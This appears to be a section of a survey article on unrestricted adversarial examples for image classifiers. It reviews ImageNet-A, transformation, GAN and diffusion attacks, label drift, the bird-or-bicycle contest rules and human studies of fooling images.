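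They downloaded photographs with matching tags from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo, then ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each photograph. They deleted a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15 percent. This left the following numbers of dragonfly photographs.

| Stage | Dragonfly photographs left |
|---|---|
| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 |
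| ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 |
| Limit of 15 photographs per kind of confusion | 1,452 |
| Selection by hand | 80 |

The limit in the third row keeps a few common mistakes from dominating the dataset. It also implies that the shortlisted dragonflies had at least 97 different wrong labels. About one download in a thousand ended up in ImageNet-A, but that is not an error rate, because the ten-crop rule removed photographs that the networks might get wrong on a single run. Hendrycks and colleagues could also have picked hundreds more dragonflies with more time.

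DenseNet-121, which was not used to filter the dataset, classified about 2 percent of ImageNet-A correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually get 90 percent or more right on normal photographs of the same 200 classes, and random guessing would get 0.5 percent right. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students would classify about 90 percent of ImageNet-A correctly.

Training against norm-bounded attacks did not help. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch in the usual way had an accuracy of 2.17 percent, and an adversarially trained one had 1.68 percent. The best of several data augmentation methods, which pastes pieces of one image into another, reached 7.3 percent. Newer architectures did better, up to 28.2 percent for the vision transformer DeiT-base.

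If errors on the data manifold are ordinary generalization errors, as Stutz and colleagues argue, more varied training photographs should help. The results support this only when the increase in training data is very large. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on 80 percent of ImageNet-A left its accuracy on the remaining photographs below 2 percent. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many images as ImageNet-1K, raised accuracy to 11.41 percent. But Li and colleagues cite a 2020 result of 83.7 percent from EfficientNet-L2, a much larger network trained on a vast number of extra images. They warn that images collected from the internet may come from the same sources as ImageNet-A, so part of such a gain could be due to leakage. Even so, the 2 percent figure applies to early networks trained on ImageNet-1K, and by 2020 it was no longer true of classifiers in general.

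### Backgrounds, small objects and wrong labels

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate photographs and found that classifiers often respond to things that merely accompany an object. Classifiers associate feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, and dumpsters with garbage trucks. For pictures of a swimming alligator, the predictions switched among cliff, lynx and fox squirrel.

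Li and colleagues argue that the background explains much of the difficulty of ImageNet-A. In ordinary ImageNet photographs, the object is usually large and in a typical setting. In ImageNet-A, it is often small, surrounded by clutter or somewhere unusual, such as a stingray on a shore. They applied a saliency method, which highlights the parts of a picture that contribute most to a classifier's answer, to 100 random ImageNet-A photographs. In about 70 percent of the wrong answers, the highlighted area did not overlap the object.

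They then asked ten volunteers to draw a box around each object, and ran the classifiers on the contents of the boxes.

| Classifier | Full photograph | Cropped to the object |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 25.17% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85% | 34.80% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09% | 49.29% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.73% | 59.63% |

AdvProp is a training method that adds adversarial examples to the training data. The ResNet-50 row exaggerates the effect because the dataset contains only photographs that this kind of network got wrong, so almost any change to them could make some answers right. The other rows are better evidence, and they also show large gains.

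Cropping removes the background but also enlarges the object, because the classifier rescales every input to a fixed size. To separate these effects, Li and colleagues repeated the ResNet-50 test with the objects kept close to their original size. Accuracy was 16.94 percent, so enlargement accounts for about the last eight points.

The volunteers also found photographs that did not belong in the dataset. One had the label "ambulance" but contained no ambulance, and a photograph of a lynx also contained chairs, which its label did not cover. Li and colleagues removed 127 such photographs, or 1.7 percent, far too few to explain the low scores. ImageNet-A has a much smaller share of such errors than most of the sets of None images in the previous section.

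People may find the photographs harder than the 90 percent estimate suggests. Li and colleagues made a subset of 3,286 photographs, trimmed so that the object fills about as much of the picture as usual, and tested two people who had scored at least 90 percent on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On 600 pictures from the subset, they scored 79.5 and 76.7 percent, and both got the same 47 pictures wrong. EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp did much worse, scoring 49.57 percent on the whole subset. Two people are a small sample, and some of their mistakes may come from confusing similar classes rather than failing to see the object, but a few of these images are probably ambiguous.

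Wrong answers on ImageNet-A are also not always confident, because the filter required low confidence in the correct class, not high confidence in a wrong one. ResNeXt-50 labeled a lynx on a wooden bridge "park bench" with 72.8 percent confidence, but it labeled a snake on stony ground "stone wall" with only 32.2 percent. A confidence threshold of 70 percent would reject the answer for the snake but accept those for the lynx and the stingray.

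### Rotation, translation and colour

Selection depends on finding a suitable photograph. With a transformation, the attacker starts from any labeled photograph and makes a change that people would consider irrelevant to the label. The simplest changes are rotation and translation. If $(u, v)$ is the position of a pixel relative to the centre of the image, they move it to

$$(u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + a,\;\; u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + b)$$

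where $\theta$ is the angle and $a$ and $b$ are the shifts. People barely notice a shift of one pixel, but it can be enormous when measured with a norm. Take a CIFAR-10-sized image with a black left half and a white right half. Shifting it by one pixel changes a column of 32 pixels, or 96 values, from one extreme to the other. The L-infinity distance is 1, about 32 times the usual limit of 8/255, and the L2 distance is 9.8, almost 20 times the usual limit of 0.5.

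The attacker chooses only three numbers, an angle and two shifts, so the attack needs no gradient. Trying every whole-degree angle from −30 to 30 with every shift of up to three pixels in each direction takes 2,989 runs of the classifier. The attacker can submit the version on which the classifier does worst. Song and colleagues treat earlier attacks based on geometric distortion, occlusion and lighting as special cases of their framework, in which a photograph and a transformation together act as a simple image generator.

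A transformed image keeps its original label only within limits that somebody has to set. A slightly tilted 6 is still a 6, but rotating it 180 degrees makes it a 9. Rotation in three dimensions raises the same issue, because an object seen from an odd angle, like the rendered school buses in *Strike (with) a Pose*, may be hard to name at a glance.

Colour changes can also go too far. An orange turned yellow may look like a lemon, though a blue school bus is still a school bus. One early attack, SAE, shifts the hue and saturation of an image. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, tested it on a ResNet-50 and report a success rate of 88.0 percent. The same pictures fooled nine other networks 36.4 percent of the time on average. These rates include errors the networks make without the attack, since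 the ten networks misclassified an average of 6.8 percent of the unaltered photographs.

### Searching over written edits

Image editors that follow written instructions allow much larger transformations. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) describes Adversarial Scenario Attack (ASA), which searches over such instructions instead of pixels. ASA needs the classifier's scores but not its parameters.

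ASA uses three kinds of edit, which change the background, the weather and atmosphere, or the material and colour of surfaces. In each round, a multimodal language model (one that takes images as well as text) proposes one instruction of each kind. An image editor, FLUX.2, carries them out, and the attack scores each edited picture $x_p$ by

$$J(p) = \max_{c \neq y} F_c(x_p) - F_y(x_p)$$

Here $p$ is the instruction, $y$ is the original label and $F_c$ is the classifier's score for class $c$. The classifier is wrong when $J(p)$ is positive. If no edit succeeds, the language model receives the results and proposes more specific versions of the best instruction. The attack also combines different kinds of instructions, such as a new background and fog, and keeps a combination only if it raises $J(p)$.

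With at most 100 queries per photograph, ASA fooled a ResNet-50 on 94.1 percent of photographs, and its successful attacks took 9.1 queries on average. MambaVision, a newer design, was the hardest of the eight networks to fool, at 77.9 percent. The two adversarially trained networks were the easiest, at 95.9 and 97.7 percent. Adversarial training evidently gave them little protection against these edits, but the result doesn't show that it made them worse, because they are also older designs.

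Many instructions also worked on other photographs. Song, Go and Jung applied instructions they had found using a ConvNeXt network, unchanged, to 21,500 new photographs of the same classes. Eleven networks misclassified an average of 43.8 percent of the edited photographs. This figure overstates the effect of the edits because it includes photographs that the networks would have misclassified anyway. Instructions from a simplified search without guidance provide a better comparison, and they produced errors 31.3 percent of the time. The difference suggests that the full search finds weaknesses that apply to a class of objects rather than to a single picture.

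Each edited image keeps the label of the original photograph, but changing an object's material can change what it appears to be. ASA therefore uses the language model to check whether the main subject is still the same in both images. This should catch gross failures, but the same model also proposes the edits, so anything it tends to miss could affect both steps.

A new background may also introduce an object from another ImageNet class. Song, Go and Jung do not count that class as a wrong answer if the instruction names it, as 0.9 to 6.5 percent of the instructions did. This rule would not cover an object that the editor added without being asked. Such an object would be a new form of the incidental contamination that Bitterwolf and colleagues found in sets of None images.

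### Searching a generator's latent space

Song and colleagues generated images without a starting photograph. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make pictures that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Their generator takes a class label and a list of random numbers, the latent code $z$, so $g(z, A)$ should be a picture of class $A$. Their GAN also includes an auxiliary classifier that learns to recognize the classes.

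To find a picture of class $A$ that the target classifier calls $B$, the attack starts from a random code $z^0$ with $m$ numbers and looks for a code that minimizes

$$-\log p_f(B \mid g(z,A)) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max(|z_i - z_i^0| - \varepsilon,\, 0) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log p_c(A \mid g(z,A))$$

The first term is small when the target classifier $f$ is confident in $B$. The second penalizes moving any number in the code by more than $\varepsilon$ from its starting value, which keeps the search from ending at the same picture every time. The third is small when the auxiliary classifier $c$ is confident in $A$. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the terms.

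The third term substitutes for human judgement only during the search. For the final count, Song and colleagues showed each picture to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who could choose a class or press "N/A" if the picture did not look legitimate or fitted no class. The majority answer became the label. On real MNIST digits, the majority was right 99.6 percent of the time.

They tested the attack on certified defences, which are classifiers with a mathematical proof that no change up to a given size can make them mislabel certain images. The table shows the results for two such classifiers on MNIST, with proofs for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The digit columns give the share of generated pictures that people recognized as the intended digit.

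| Classifier by | Limit on success within the ball | All digits | Digit 1 | Digit 7 | Digit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 35.0% | 86.6% | 48.3% | 80.8% | 96.8% |
| Kolter and Wong | 5.8% | 88.8% | 57.3% | 81.4% | 96.3% |

For the second classifier, the proof guarantees that an attack within the ball can succeed on at most 5.8 percent of the existing images. Of the pictures made from scratch that fooled the classifier, 88.8 percent were clear examples of the intended digit. Song and colleagues point out that this does not break the defence, which assumes a different threat model. The two percentages also have different denominators, and because the second counts only pictures that had already fooled the classifier, it is not the chance that a single search succeeds.

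Adversarially trained classifiers did no better. Song and colleagues chose a target class for each picture and report that their attack succeeded 85.2 percent of the time on MNIST, 84.2 percent on house numbers and 91.1 percent on faces, which the classifier labeled female or male. The best published norm-bounded attack on the MNIST classifier succeeded 10.4 percent of the time.

The generated digits were recognizable but not perfect imitations. When workers saw one next to a real digit, they picked out the generated one 76.8 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They picked out digits altered by an ordinary attack 92.9 percent of the time when the changes were large enough for the attack to reach a similar success rate.

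The digits also transferred poorly. Song and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet on digits that had fooled the adversarially trained MNIST classifier and whose labels people had confirmed. It classified 92.7 percent of them correctly, so most were not digits that any classifier would misread. Adding a small optimized noise pattern to the images lowered the ResNet's accuracy to 73.8 percent.

### Guidance in diffusion models

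GANs can produce good digits and faces but are less reliable on varied photographs. Later attacks mostly use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise $x_T$ and removes a little at a time until it reaches a clean image $x_0$. An attacker can influence the result at many of these steps.

Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, use two influences at each step. The first, called classifier-free guidance, makes the picture show class $A$. The model estimates the noise once with the class label and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

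$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+s)\,\epsilon(x_t, A) - s\,\epsilon(x_t)$$

Removing this estimated noise gives a slightly cleaner picture $\bar{x}_{t-1}$. The attack then moves that picture in the direction that raises the target classifier's probability for $B$:

$$\tilde{x}_{t-1} = \bar{x}_{t-1} + \sigma_t^2\, s_a\, \nabla \log p_f(B \mid \bar{x}_{t-1})$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the amount of random noise in that step and $s_a$ sets the strength of the push. The later denoising steps smooth out any unnatural traces the push leaves. ScoreAdv can also copy in the most important parts of a real photograph of class $A$, which should help keep the class recognizable. Finally, it adjusts the starting noise and repeats the process up to three times.

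ScoreAdv reports a success rate of 97.6 percent against a ResNet-50 whose gradients it used. The same images fooled nine other networks 51.2 percent of the time on average. In the same comparison, AdvDiffuser, a 2023 method that adds conventional adversarial perturbations during sampling, reached 91.4 percent on the ResNet-50 and averaged 45.6 percent on the other networks. NatADiff steers sampling towards the region where the true class and the adversarial class meet, which may help its images fool other networks but also makes people more likely to be unsure which of the two classes they see.

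Huang and Tang measured image quality with four automatic measures. FID compares two sets of images through the statistics of a network's internal features. LPIPS compares the features of two individual images, while PSNR and SSIM compare their pixels more directly. ScoreAdv scored best on all four, though its FID of 44.9 was barely better than AdvDiffuser's 45.4. These measures detect visible damage and departures from a reference picture, but they don't identify what the picture shows.

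Jiang and colleagues start with an existing photograph and fine-tune a small set of added weights so that the diffusion model reproduces it reliably. They then run the photograph backwards through the model to obtain its latent code, and change the code to mislead a known classifier, with further guidance during denoising. Each number in the code may change by at most 0.4. This limit defines a norm ball, but in latent space, where nobody can assume that the label stays the same throughout the ball.

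The strongest version of their method, APA, fooled the ResNet-50 it was built on 99.7 percent of the time and nine other networks 88.0 percent of the time on average. A variant that changes the representation of the text prompt instead of the latent code stays much closer to the photograph, with an LPIPS distance of 0.09 rather than 0.23, but it fooled the other networks only 62.1 percent of the time on average. Some of the extra success therefore seems to come from changing the picture more. Jiang and colleagues also used an automatic aesthetic score, which was higher for the attacked pictures (5.39) than for the original photographs (4.99). This score may be a fair guide to attractiveness, but it cannot show that the object is still there.

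### When the picture stops showing the intended class

Suppose the search starts from a generated 1 and the target class is 7. Adding a short bar at the top raises the classifier's score for 7, so the search makes the bar longer. At first, people still see a 1, so an output of "7" is wrong. As the bar grows, people begin to disagree and the image is ambiguous. Eventually they see a 7, and the output is correct. The search may also distort the digit until it looks like no digit at all, which makes it a None image. An attack that only checks whether the classifier outputs "7" counts all of these images as successes.

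This is called label drift, and it explains the low figures for the digit 1 in the results on certified defences. The classifier's answer differed from the requested digit for every picture in that experiment, so the success rate would have been 100 percent without the workers' votes. With them, it was 86.6 and 88.8 percent overall, and about half for the 1s. A 1 has so few features that a small addition may turn it into something else.

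The auxiliary classifier in the objective is meant to prevent drift, but it is also a neural network, so the search can find a picture that fools both networks and that no person would call a 1. Some drifted images may also pass the workers' vote, because a majority needs only three of the five workers. The bird-or-bicycle contest requires all its judges to agree.

Drift matters more as classifiers improve. Suppose a generator is used to make 10,000 images of birds and produces 9,500 recognizable birds and 500 failures, and the classifier never classifies a failure as a bird.

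| Share of real birds the classifier gets wrong | Real errors | Generator failures | Failures as a share of all disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 500 | 10% |
| 1% | 95 | 500 | 84% |

If the classifier were perfect, every disagreement between it and the generator would be the generator's failure. Searching for disagreements finds more of them, but the additional ones may be generator failures or classifier errors. Song and colleagues argue, under what they call relatively strong assumptions, that the classifier is more likely to be at fault. Their human votes support this for 2018 classifiers on digits and faces, which they chose partly because workers can label them easily. Those votes don't establish that the same is true of a much better classifier on a thousand kinds of photograph.

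Diffusion attacks can also drift away from $A$ for another reason. The push towards $B$ in ScoreAdv has the same form as classifier guidance, an established way of making a diffusion model generate a picture of $B$. The result can be a deceptive picture of $A$ or simply a picture of $B$, depending on how strong the push is and how well the classifier's gradient captures what $B$ looks like. ScoreAdv's algorithm accepts a picture as soon as the target classifier labels it $B$, without testing whether it still shows $A$.

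Jiang and colleagues report that even slight changes to a latent code can cause severe "semantic drift", and that an attack optimized for both success and similarity tends to increase success by reducing similarity. When they combined the two goals in one stage, putting more weight on similarity made the pictures more faithful but the attack less successful. Their two-stage method is meant to avoid this trade-off, but the evidence that it does comes from similarity scores rather than from people naming the object.

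| Attack | Highest success rate reported above | Check on whether the class survived |
|---|---|---|
| Latent search with a GAN (2018) | 91.1% | Majority of five people |
| ASA (2026) | 97.7% | A multimodal language model |
| ScoreAdv (2025) | 97.6% | Similarity and quality scores |
| APA (2025) | 99.7% | Similarity and aesthetic scores |

The attacks with automatic checks have higher reported success, but they also use newer generators and different classifiers, so the table does not show how much of the difference comes from images drifting away from the intended class. Only the 2018 figure is limited to images that most people would assign to that class.

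## How people decide which class an image belongs to

An image inside a small norm ball is given the same label as the original image at the ball's center. A bird drawn by a generative model and a pattern evolved from random noise have no original, so a person has to decide what each one shows before anyone can call the classifier's answer wrong.

Some tasks have a right answer that doesn't depend on people's judgment. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, give the example of deciding whether a number is prime, which a model should get right even if people in a hurry would not. Classifying an ordinary photograph comes close to this, because there was a real object in front of the camera. But they consider it "philosophically difficult" to define the true class of an image that is not a picture of a real object.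 In their experiments, they avoid the problem by changing photographs only slightly and assuming that the original label still holds. Without a labeled original, the class has to come from people's answers, so it depends on the question, the options and the rule for combining the answers.

### Judges in the bird-or-bicycle contest

The contest proposed by Brown and colleagues has unusually detailed rules for deciding an image's class. At least three judges say whether each submitted picture contains a bird, or any depiction of one, and then answer the same question about a bicycle. They choose from four answers, ranging from "definitely yes" to "definitely no". To choose "definitely yes", a judge must also be confident "that no other tasker will guess 'no'", so judges have to predict each other's answers as well as describe the picture.

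A picture counts as a bird or a bicycle only if every judge answers "definitely yes" for that class and "definitely no" for the other. The object must also fill at least half the image, lie completely inside the frame and have nothing in front of it. Toys, drawings and sculptures do not count, but photorealistic computer renderings do.

These conditions exclude many pictures that people would label without hesitation. The upside-down bird doesn't qualify if the branch hides its toes, and a small bird in a cluttered garden doesn't qualify because of its size. Photographs like the harder ones in ImageNet-A would often be excluded too. It also isn't always clear whether a picture meets the conditions. Ecosyste.ms' *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples issues and pull requests*, a list of questions posted about the contest's code, includes a request for the definition of "occluded".

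The detailed proposal requires a defence to answer on 80 percent of clean pictures, make no mistakes on those, and withstand every attack picture from earlier rounds. It may abstain on any number of attack pictures, so a model that answers only on clean portraits of a bird or bicycle could win fairly.

A review board makes a defence eligible for the main prize by "staking" it, which means attaching a small reward for breaking it. Teams can also stake their defences with their own money. The first staked defence to survive for 90 days wins half of the prize pool, and the other half is for attackers. Each attacking team may submit ten pictures a day. The organizers publish the submissions every week and send them to the judges.

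Defenders who find an accepted picture ambiguous can appeal to the board, which may ask more judges or decide itself. Before awarding the main prize, the board also re-examines every attack picture that the judges rejected. The 90-day rule therefore depends on reliable image labeling as much as on a strong classifier, because one wrongly accepted picture would end a defence's run.

### Discarded images

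In *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Brown and Olsson (2018) exclude some images to make the contest as easy as possible for defenders. One is a picture of a bird on a bicycle, which they call ambiguous. People can see what is in it, but two labels fit. They also exclude two None images, random noise and an aerial photograph of a park, because neither is obviously a bird or a bicycle.

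Suppose a defence labels every image of static "bird" with 99.99 percent confidence. An attacker could submit ten of these images a day for 90 days and win nothing, because the judges would reject all 900. The defence could therefore win the prize despite this fault.

The organizers could have used the same questionnaire to include None images. If every judge answered "definitely no" to both questions, the picture would count as neither a bird nor a bicycle, and any classifier answer except "abstain" would be a confident error. This would have made the contest much harder to win. Requiring unanimity would also have excluded ambiguous pictures, on which the judges are unsure or disagree.

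### The warm-up

Before opening the contest, the organizers ran a warm-up with fixed attacks. It included 1,000 pictures with changes inside an L-infinity ball, 1,000 rotated or shifted pictures and 100 pictures with changes measured by the L2 norm. Ecosyste.ms' catalogue entry for the code repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, reproduces the leaderboard. The figures below give accuracy at 80 percent coverage.

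| Classifier | Clean pictures | Rotations and shifts | L-infinity attack | L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on ImageNet | 100.0% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| ResNet trained on extra bird and bicycle pictures | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| TRADESv2, January 2019 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN, December 2019 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The last entry, by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato, also scored 100 percent on common corruptions. Perfect scores against fixed attacks are weaker evidence than they look, though. Brown and colleagues published a deliberately uninteresting defence that completely stopped both norm-ball attacks by adding a little random noise to the input and rounding the output to 0 or 1. The noise keeps moving the boundary that the L2 attack has to follow, and the rounding removes the gradual changes in output that the L-infinity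 attack relies on. Neither trick helps against an attacker who adapts to it. Nothing in the leaderboard suggests that Qin and Uesato's entry used such tricks, but the warm-up wasn't designed to rule them out.

The warm-up also avoided the difficult part of the labeling. Judges had labeled the clean images, and each attack image kept the label of the clean image it came from.

The main contest seems never to have opened. According to a status note from April 2020, the organizers were checking Qin and Uesato's claim to have solved the warm-up and preparing the launch. A December 2025 record of Brown and colleagues' repository shows that it last changed on 17 September 2020. In the meantime, users had asked whether the organizers had abandoned the contest. As far as the public record shows, no defence ever started the 90-day period, and nobody competing for a prize ever tested the judging rules.

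### SCOOTER and the assumption of one true label

Many later attacks start from a photograph and change it too much for its label to carry over automatically. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, define an unrestricted adversarial example for this case. Let $x$ be the original image, $x'$ the altered one and $f$ the classifier. As before, $o(x)$ is the label people give to $x$, here the most common one if they disagree, and $R_H(x)$ is a person's rating of how real the image looks. The altered image must meet three conditions:

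$$o(x') = o(x)$$

$$f(x') \neq o(x')$$

$$\left|\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]\right| \le \Delta$$

The label people choose most often stays the same when an image is altered, but the classifier gives a different one. The altered images look about as real as the originals.

The definition also assumes that the original image has exactly one correct label and that the classifier predicts it. This prevents an attacker from claiming success when the classifier was already wrong, or when it switches to another label that also fits. But it leaves out None images, which have no correct label, and pictures made from scratch, such as the digits Song and colleagues generated.

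The condition on labels is also weak, because it only requires the most common answer to stay the same. Suppose 95 of 100 people call the original image a bird, but after the attack 40 say "bird", 35 say "bicycle" and 25 say "teapot". The condition still holds, even though 60 people now say something other than "bird". The altered image is ambiguous and would almost always fail the contest's unanimity rule.

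### Does an image look altered, and what does it show?

Participants in the *SCOOTER* experiments rated only how real images looked, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), and did not name the objects in them. Each participant rated 50 unaltered ImageNet photographs, 50 pictures produced by one attack and six attention checks. They first had to pass a colour-blindness test and identify the altered picture in at least five of six pairs.

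346 people completed the study, with 50 to 74 for each of six attacks. Three of the attacks change colours and three use diffusion models. The attacks targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The photographs came from a set of 2,966 that each show exactly one ImageNet object.

| Attack | Type | Success against the classifier | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
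| SemAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| NCF | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

To test whether altered and real pictures look alike, Fazlija and colleagues assume that the average ratings differ by more than 0.2 points and look for evidence against this in both directions. An ordinary significance test could not show that the pictures look alike, because a study with too few participants may miss a difference. All six attacks failed the test, and even for AdvPP the gap was about 1.1 points. The choice of classifier may have contributed, since an attack may need to make larger changes to fool an adversarially trained network than an ordinary one.

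The real photographs' average ratings also varied, from 0.92 to 1.03 in four of the studies but only 0.59 among people who were also rating AdvPP's pictures. People trust the real pictures less when the altered ones are more convincing. A rating therefore depends on the other pictures in the session, so comparing small differences between studies is risky.

Whether a picture looks altered and what it shows are separate questions.

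| Image | Looks altered? | Still shows the original class? |
|---|---|---|
| A school bus recoloured bright blue | Probably | Yes |
| A cat photograph changed within a small norm ball | Usually not | Yes |
| An orange turned into a convincing lemon | No | No |
| A bird photograph buried in coloured noise | Yes | No |

Rating how real an image looks can't replace asking people to name the object in it. A classifier that labels the blue bus "ostrich" has made a confident error even if the recolouring is obvious. The lemon could get an excellent realness rating, but there is no error if the classifier labels it "lemon". Ratings do matter when an attacker needs an image to avoid raising a person's suspicion. Asking people to name the object is especially important for ACA, whose images only vaguely resemble the originals and often show the main object abstractly. It would be useful to know how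 many people still recognize it.

Automatic measures did not reliably predict the ratings. People found NCF's pictures the most obviously altered, yet these pictures had the best score on a Fréchet distance closely related to the FID measure used to evaluate ScoreAdv. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, gave a negative rating to 94.7 percent of NCF's pictures but only 29.5 percent of AdvPP's. Using it costs about $5 at most, compared with £215 for a human study, but it was least reliable on the attack that people also found hardest to spot.

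### Can people guess the machine's label?

Researchers disagree about whether people really see nothing in fooling images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people 48 of the evolved patterns from Nguyen and colleagues' work and asked which label a machine had given each one. In the simplest version, participants chose between the machine's label and a random label from the other 47 patterns, and they picked the machine's label 74 percent of the time.

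A yellow-orange blob might look more like a bagel than a pinwheel just because of its colour. Zhou and Firestone therefore ran another version in which the alternative was the network's second choice, such as "pretzel" for the bagel pattern. They also offered all 48 labels at once, and asked one group "What is this?" instead of using the guessing game. Finally, they asked people to match eight images of coloured static to labels. In every version, most participants agreed with the machine more often than chance.

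Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the same data. They calculated how often participants agreed with the machine on average, whereas the original paper mostly reported how many participants beat chance.

| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
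| Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Match static to a label, eight images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |

With 48 patterns and 48 labels, guessing produces one match on average. Someone who matched the machine on two patterns and disagreed on 46 therefore counted as agreeing with it, as did half of the people with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45 percent of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing by this method. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments agreed with the machine on even half of the patterns.

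Both calculations are correct. The count of participants is good evidence that the patterns contain something related to their labels, which fits the traces of starfish and baseballs that Nguyen and colleagues described. The averages show that, despite these traces, people rarely choose the machine's label when they have many options.

A few patterns accounted for much of the agreement between people and the machine. One labeled "chainlink fence" looks like one, so it is hardly a None image. For 21 of the 48 patterns, agreement was at or below chance. When people could choose from all 48 labels, the machine's label was on average only the ninth or tenth most popular answer.

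### Changing the options

Dujmović and colleagues then tested how much the alternative labels matter. They showed 200 participants ten of the patterns, with four labels for each. Half the participants saw the network's label with three random ones, and the other half saw it with three labels for objects that shared some visible feature with the pattern. For an orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", the similar alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement with the network was 49.8 percent with random alternatives and 28.5 percent with similar ones, when guessing would give 25 percent. The network had picked "volcano" from a thousand labels, including those three, with over 99 percent confidence.

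These numbers depend on who picks the alternative labels. The researchers chose the similar labels by their own judgement, and choosing labels that fit a pattern better than the machine's label does can lower agreement. Random labels raise it, because most of them fit badly. Dujmović and colleagues object to using the network's second choice as a seemingly more neutral alternative, because a network with over 99 percent confidence in its first choice gives little information about which other label a person would find plausible.

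Agreement also depends on which pattern is used for each class. In another experiment they kept the ten classes but used either the pattern people had found most like its class or the one people had found least like it. People agreed with the network well above chance on the most similar patterns and below chance on the least similar ones, though the network was equally confident about both.

Results for static are less consistent. The eight static images in the earlier study often contained a small object-like blob near the centre, as Zhou and Firestone acknowledge. Dujmović and colleagues made new static by starting from random pixels and following the gradient until AlexNet or ResNet-18 was more than 99 percent confident. Participants saw three of these images alongside photographs of the target class and had to pick the image that matched the photographs. They performed at chance overall,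 and did not do significantly better on any single image. Some static evidently contains hints that people can use, but a network can be just as confident without them.

Zhou and Firestone also conjecture that an attack's images will tend to resemble their target class if the attack is visible, robust and works on several networks, and those networks recognize objects about as well as people do. A later experiment by Dujmović and colleagues counts against this. They selected 20 patterns that at least nine of ten networks labeled alike with high confidence. When people chose between the networks' label and similar-looking alternatives, they agreed with the networks less often than chance. A defender of the conjecture could reply that these networks did not recognize objects as well as people, or that the researchers had chosen unusually tempting alternatives.

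The two sides agree more about whether people recognize these images than their papers' titles suggest. Zhou and Firestone doubt that their participants truly recognized most of the images. They distinguish looking *like* something from looking *to be* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog, for example, but nobody takes it for one. A classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot make this distinction, and their participants could not express it either.

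The main gap in the evidence is that neither study offered the answer "none of these", which would have shown directly whether people consider the patterns None images. Borji did offer "cannot tell" for his altered photographs, and people usually chose it when the changes were largest. Most of the evolved patterns would probably get a similar result, with exceptions like the chainlink fence.

### Forced choices at a glance

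The experiment by Elsayed and colleagues shows how people who are forced to choose can give consistent answers even when no answer is right. The researchers showed 38 people images briefly (for 63 milliseconds, according to Zhou and Firestone), followed by flashing patterns that cut visual processing short. Participants had to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

In one condition, people had limited time to choose between two classes, neither of which was correct. The picture might show an airplane, with small changes that made computer models classify it as a dog. If those changes had no effect on people, they would choose "dog" half the time. They chose the targeted class significantly more often than that in all three pairs of classes tested. With unlimited time and a free choice of words, they would presumably have said "airplane".

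To make the changes more likely to affect people, the researchers optimized them against several networks at once and blurred the networks' input in roughly the way the eye does. In other trials, they perturbed pictures of actual cats and dogs towards the opposite class, which made people's answers less accurate. As a control, they turned the same perturbation upside down, which damages the picture about as much without pushing it towards the other class. According to Dujmović and colleagues, accuracy fell by less than 10 percent, so people remained far more reliable than the networks.

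Rushed participants' answers are useful for studying vision, but they would make poor labels for a test set, because a participant who presses "dog" for an airplane in a hurry has not decided that the airplane belongs in the dog class.

### Ten judges and three verdicts

Suppose a fooling image consists of two rings joined by thin lines, and a classifier labels it "bicycle" with 99 percent confidence. Of ten people who look at it, two think it is a picture of a bicycle. Six see no object but find it more like a bicycle than a bird. The other two see no resemblance to either. If forced to choose, one picks "bicycle" and the other picks "bird."

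| Question put to the judges | Answers | Verdict on the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Bird or bicycle? | 9 bicycle, 1 bird | Correct |
| Bird, bicycle or none? | 2 bicycle, 8 none | Confident error |
| Definitely a bird or definitely a bicycle, by unanimous vote? | No agreement | Image discarded, no verdict |

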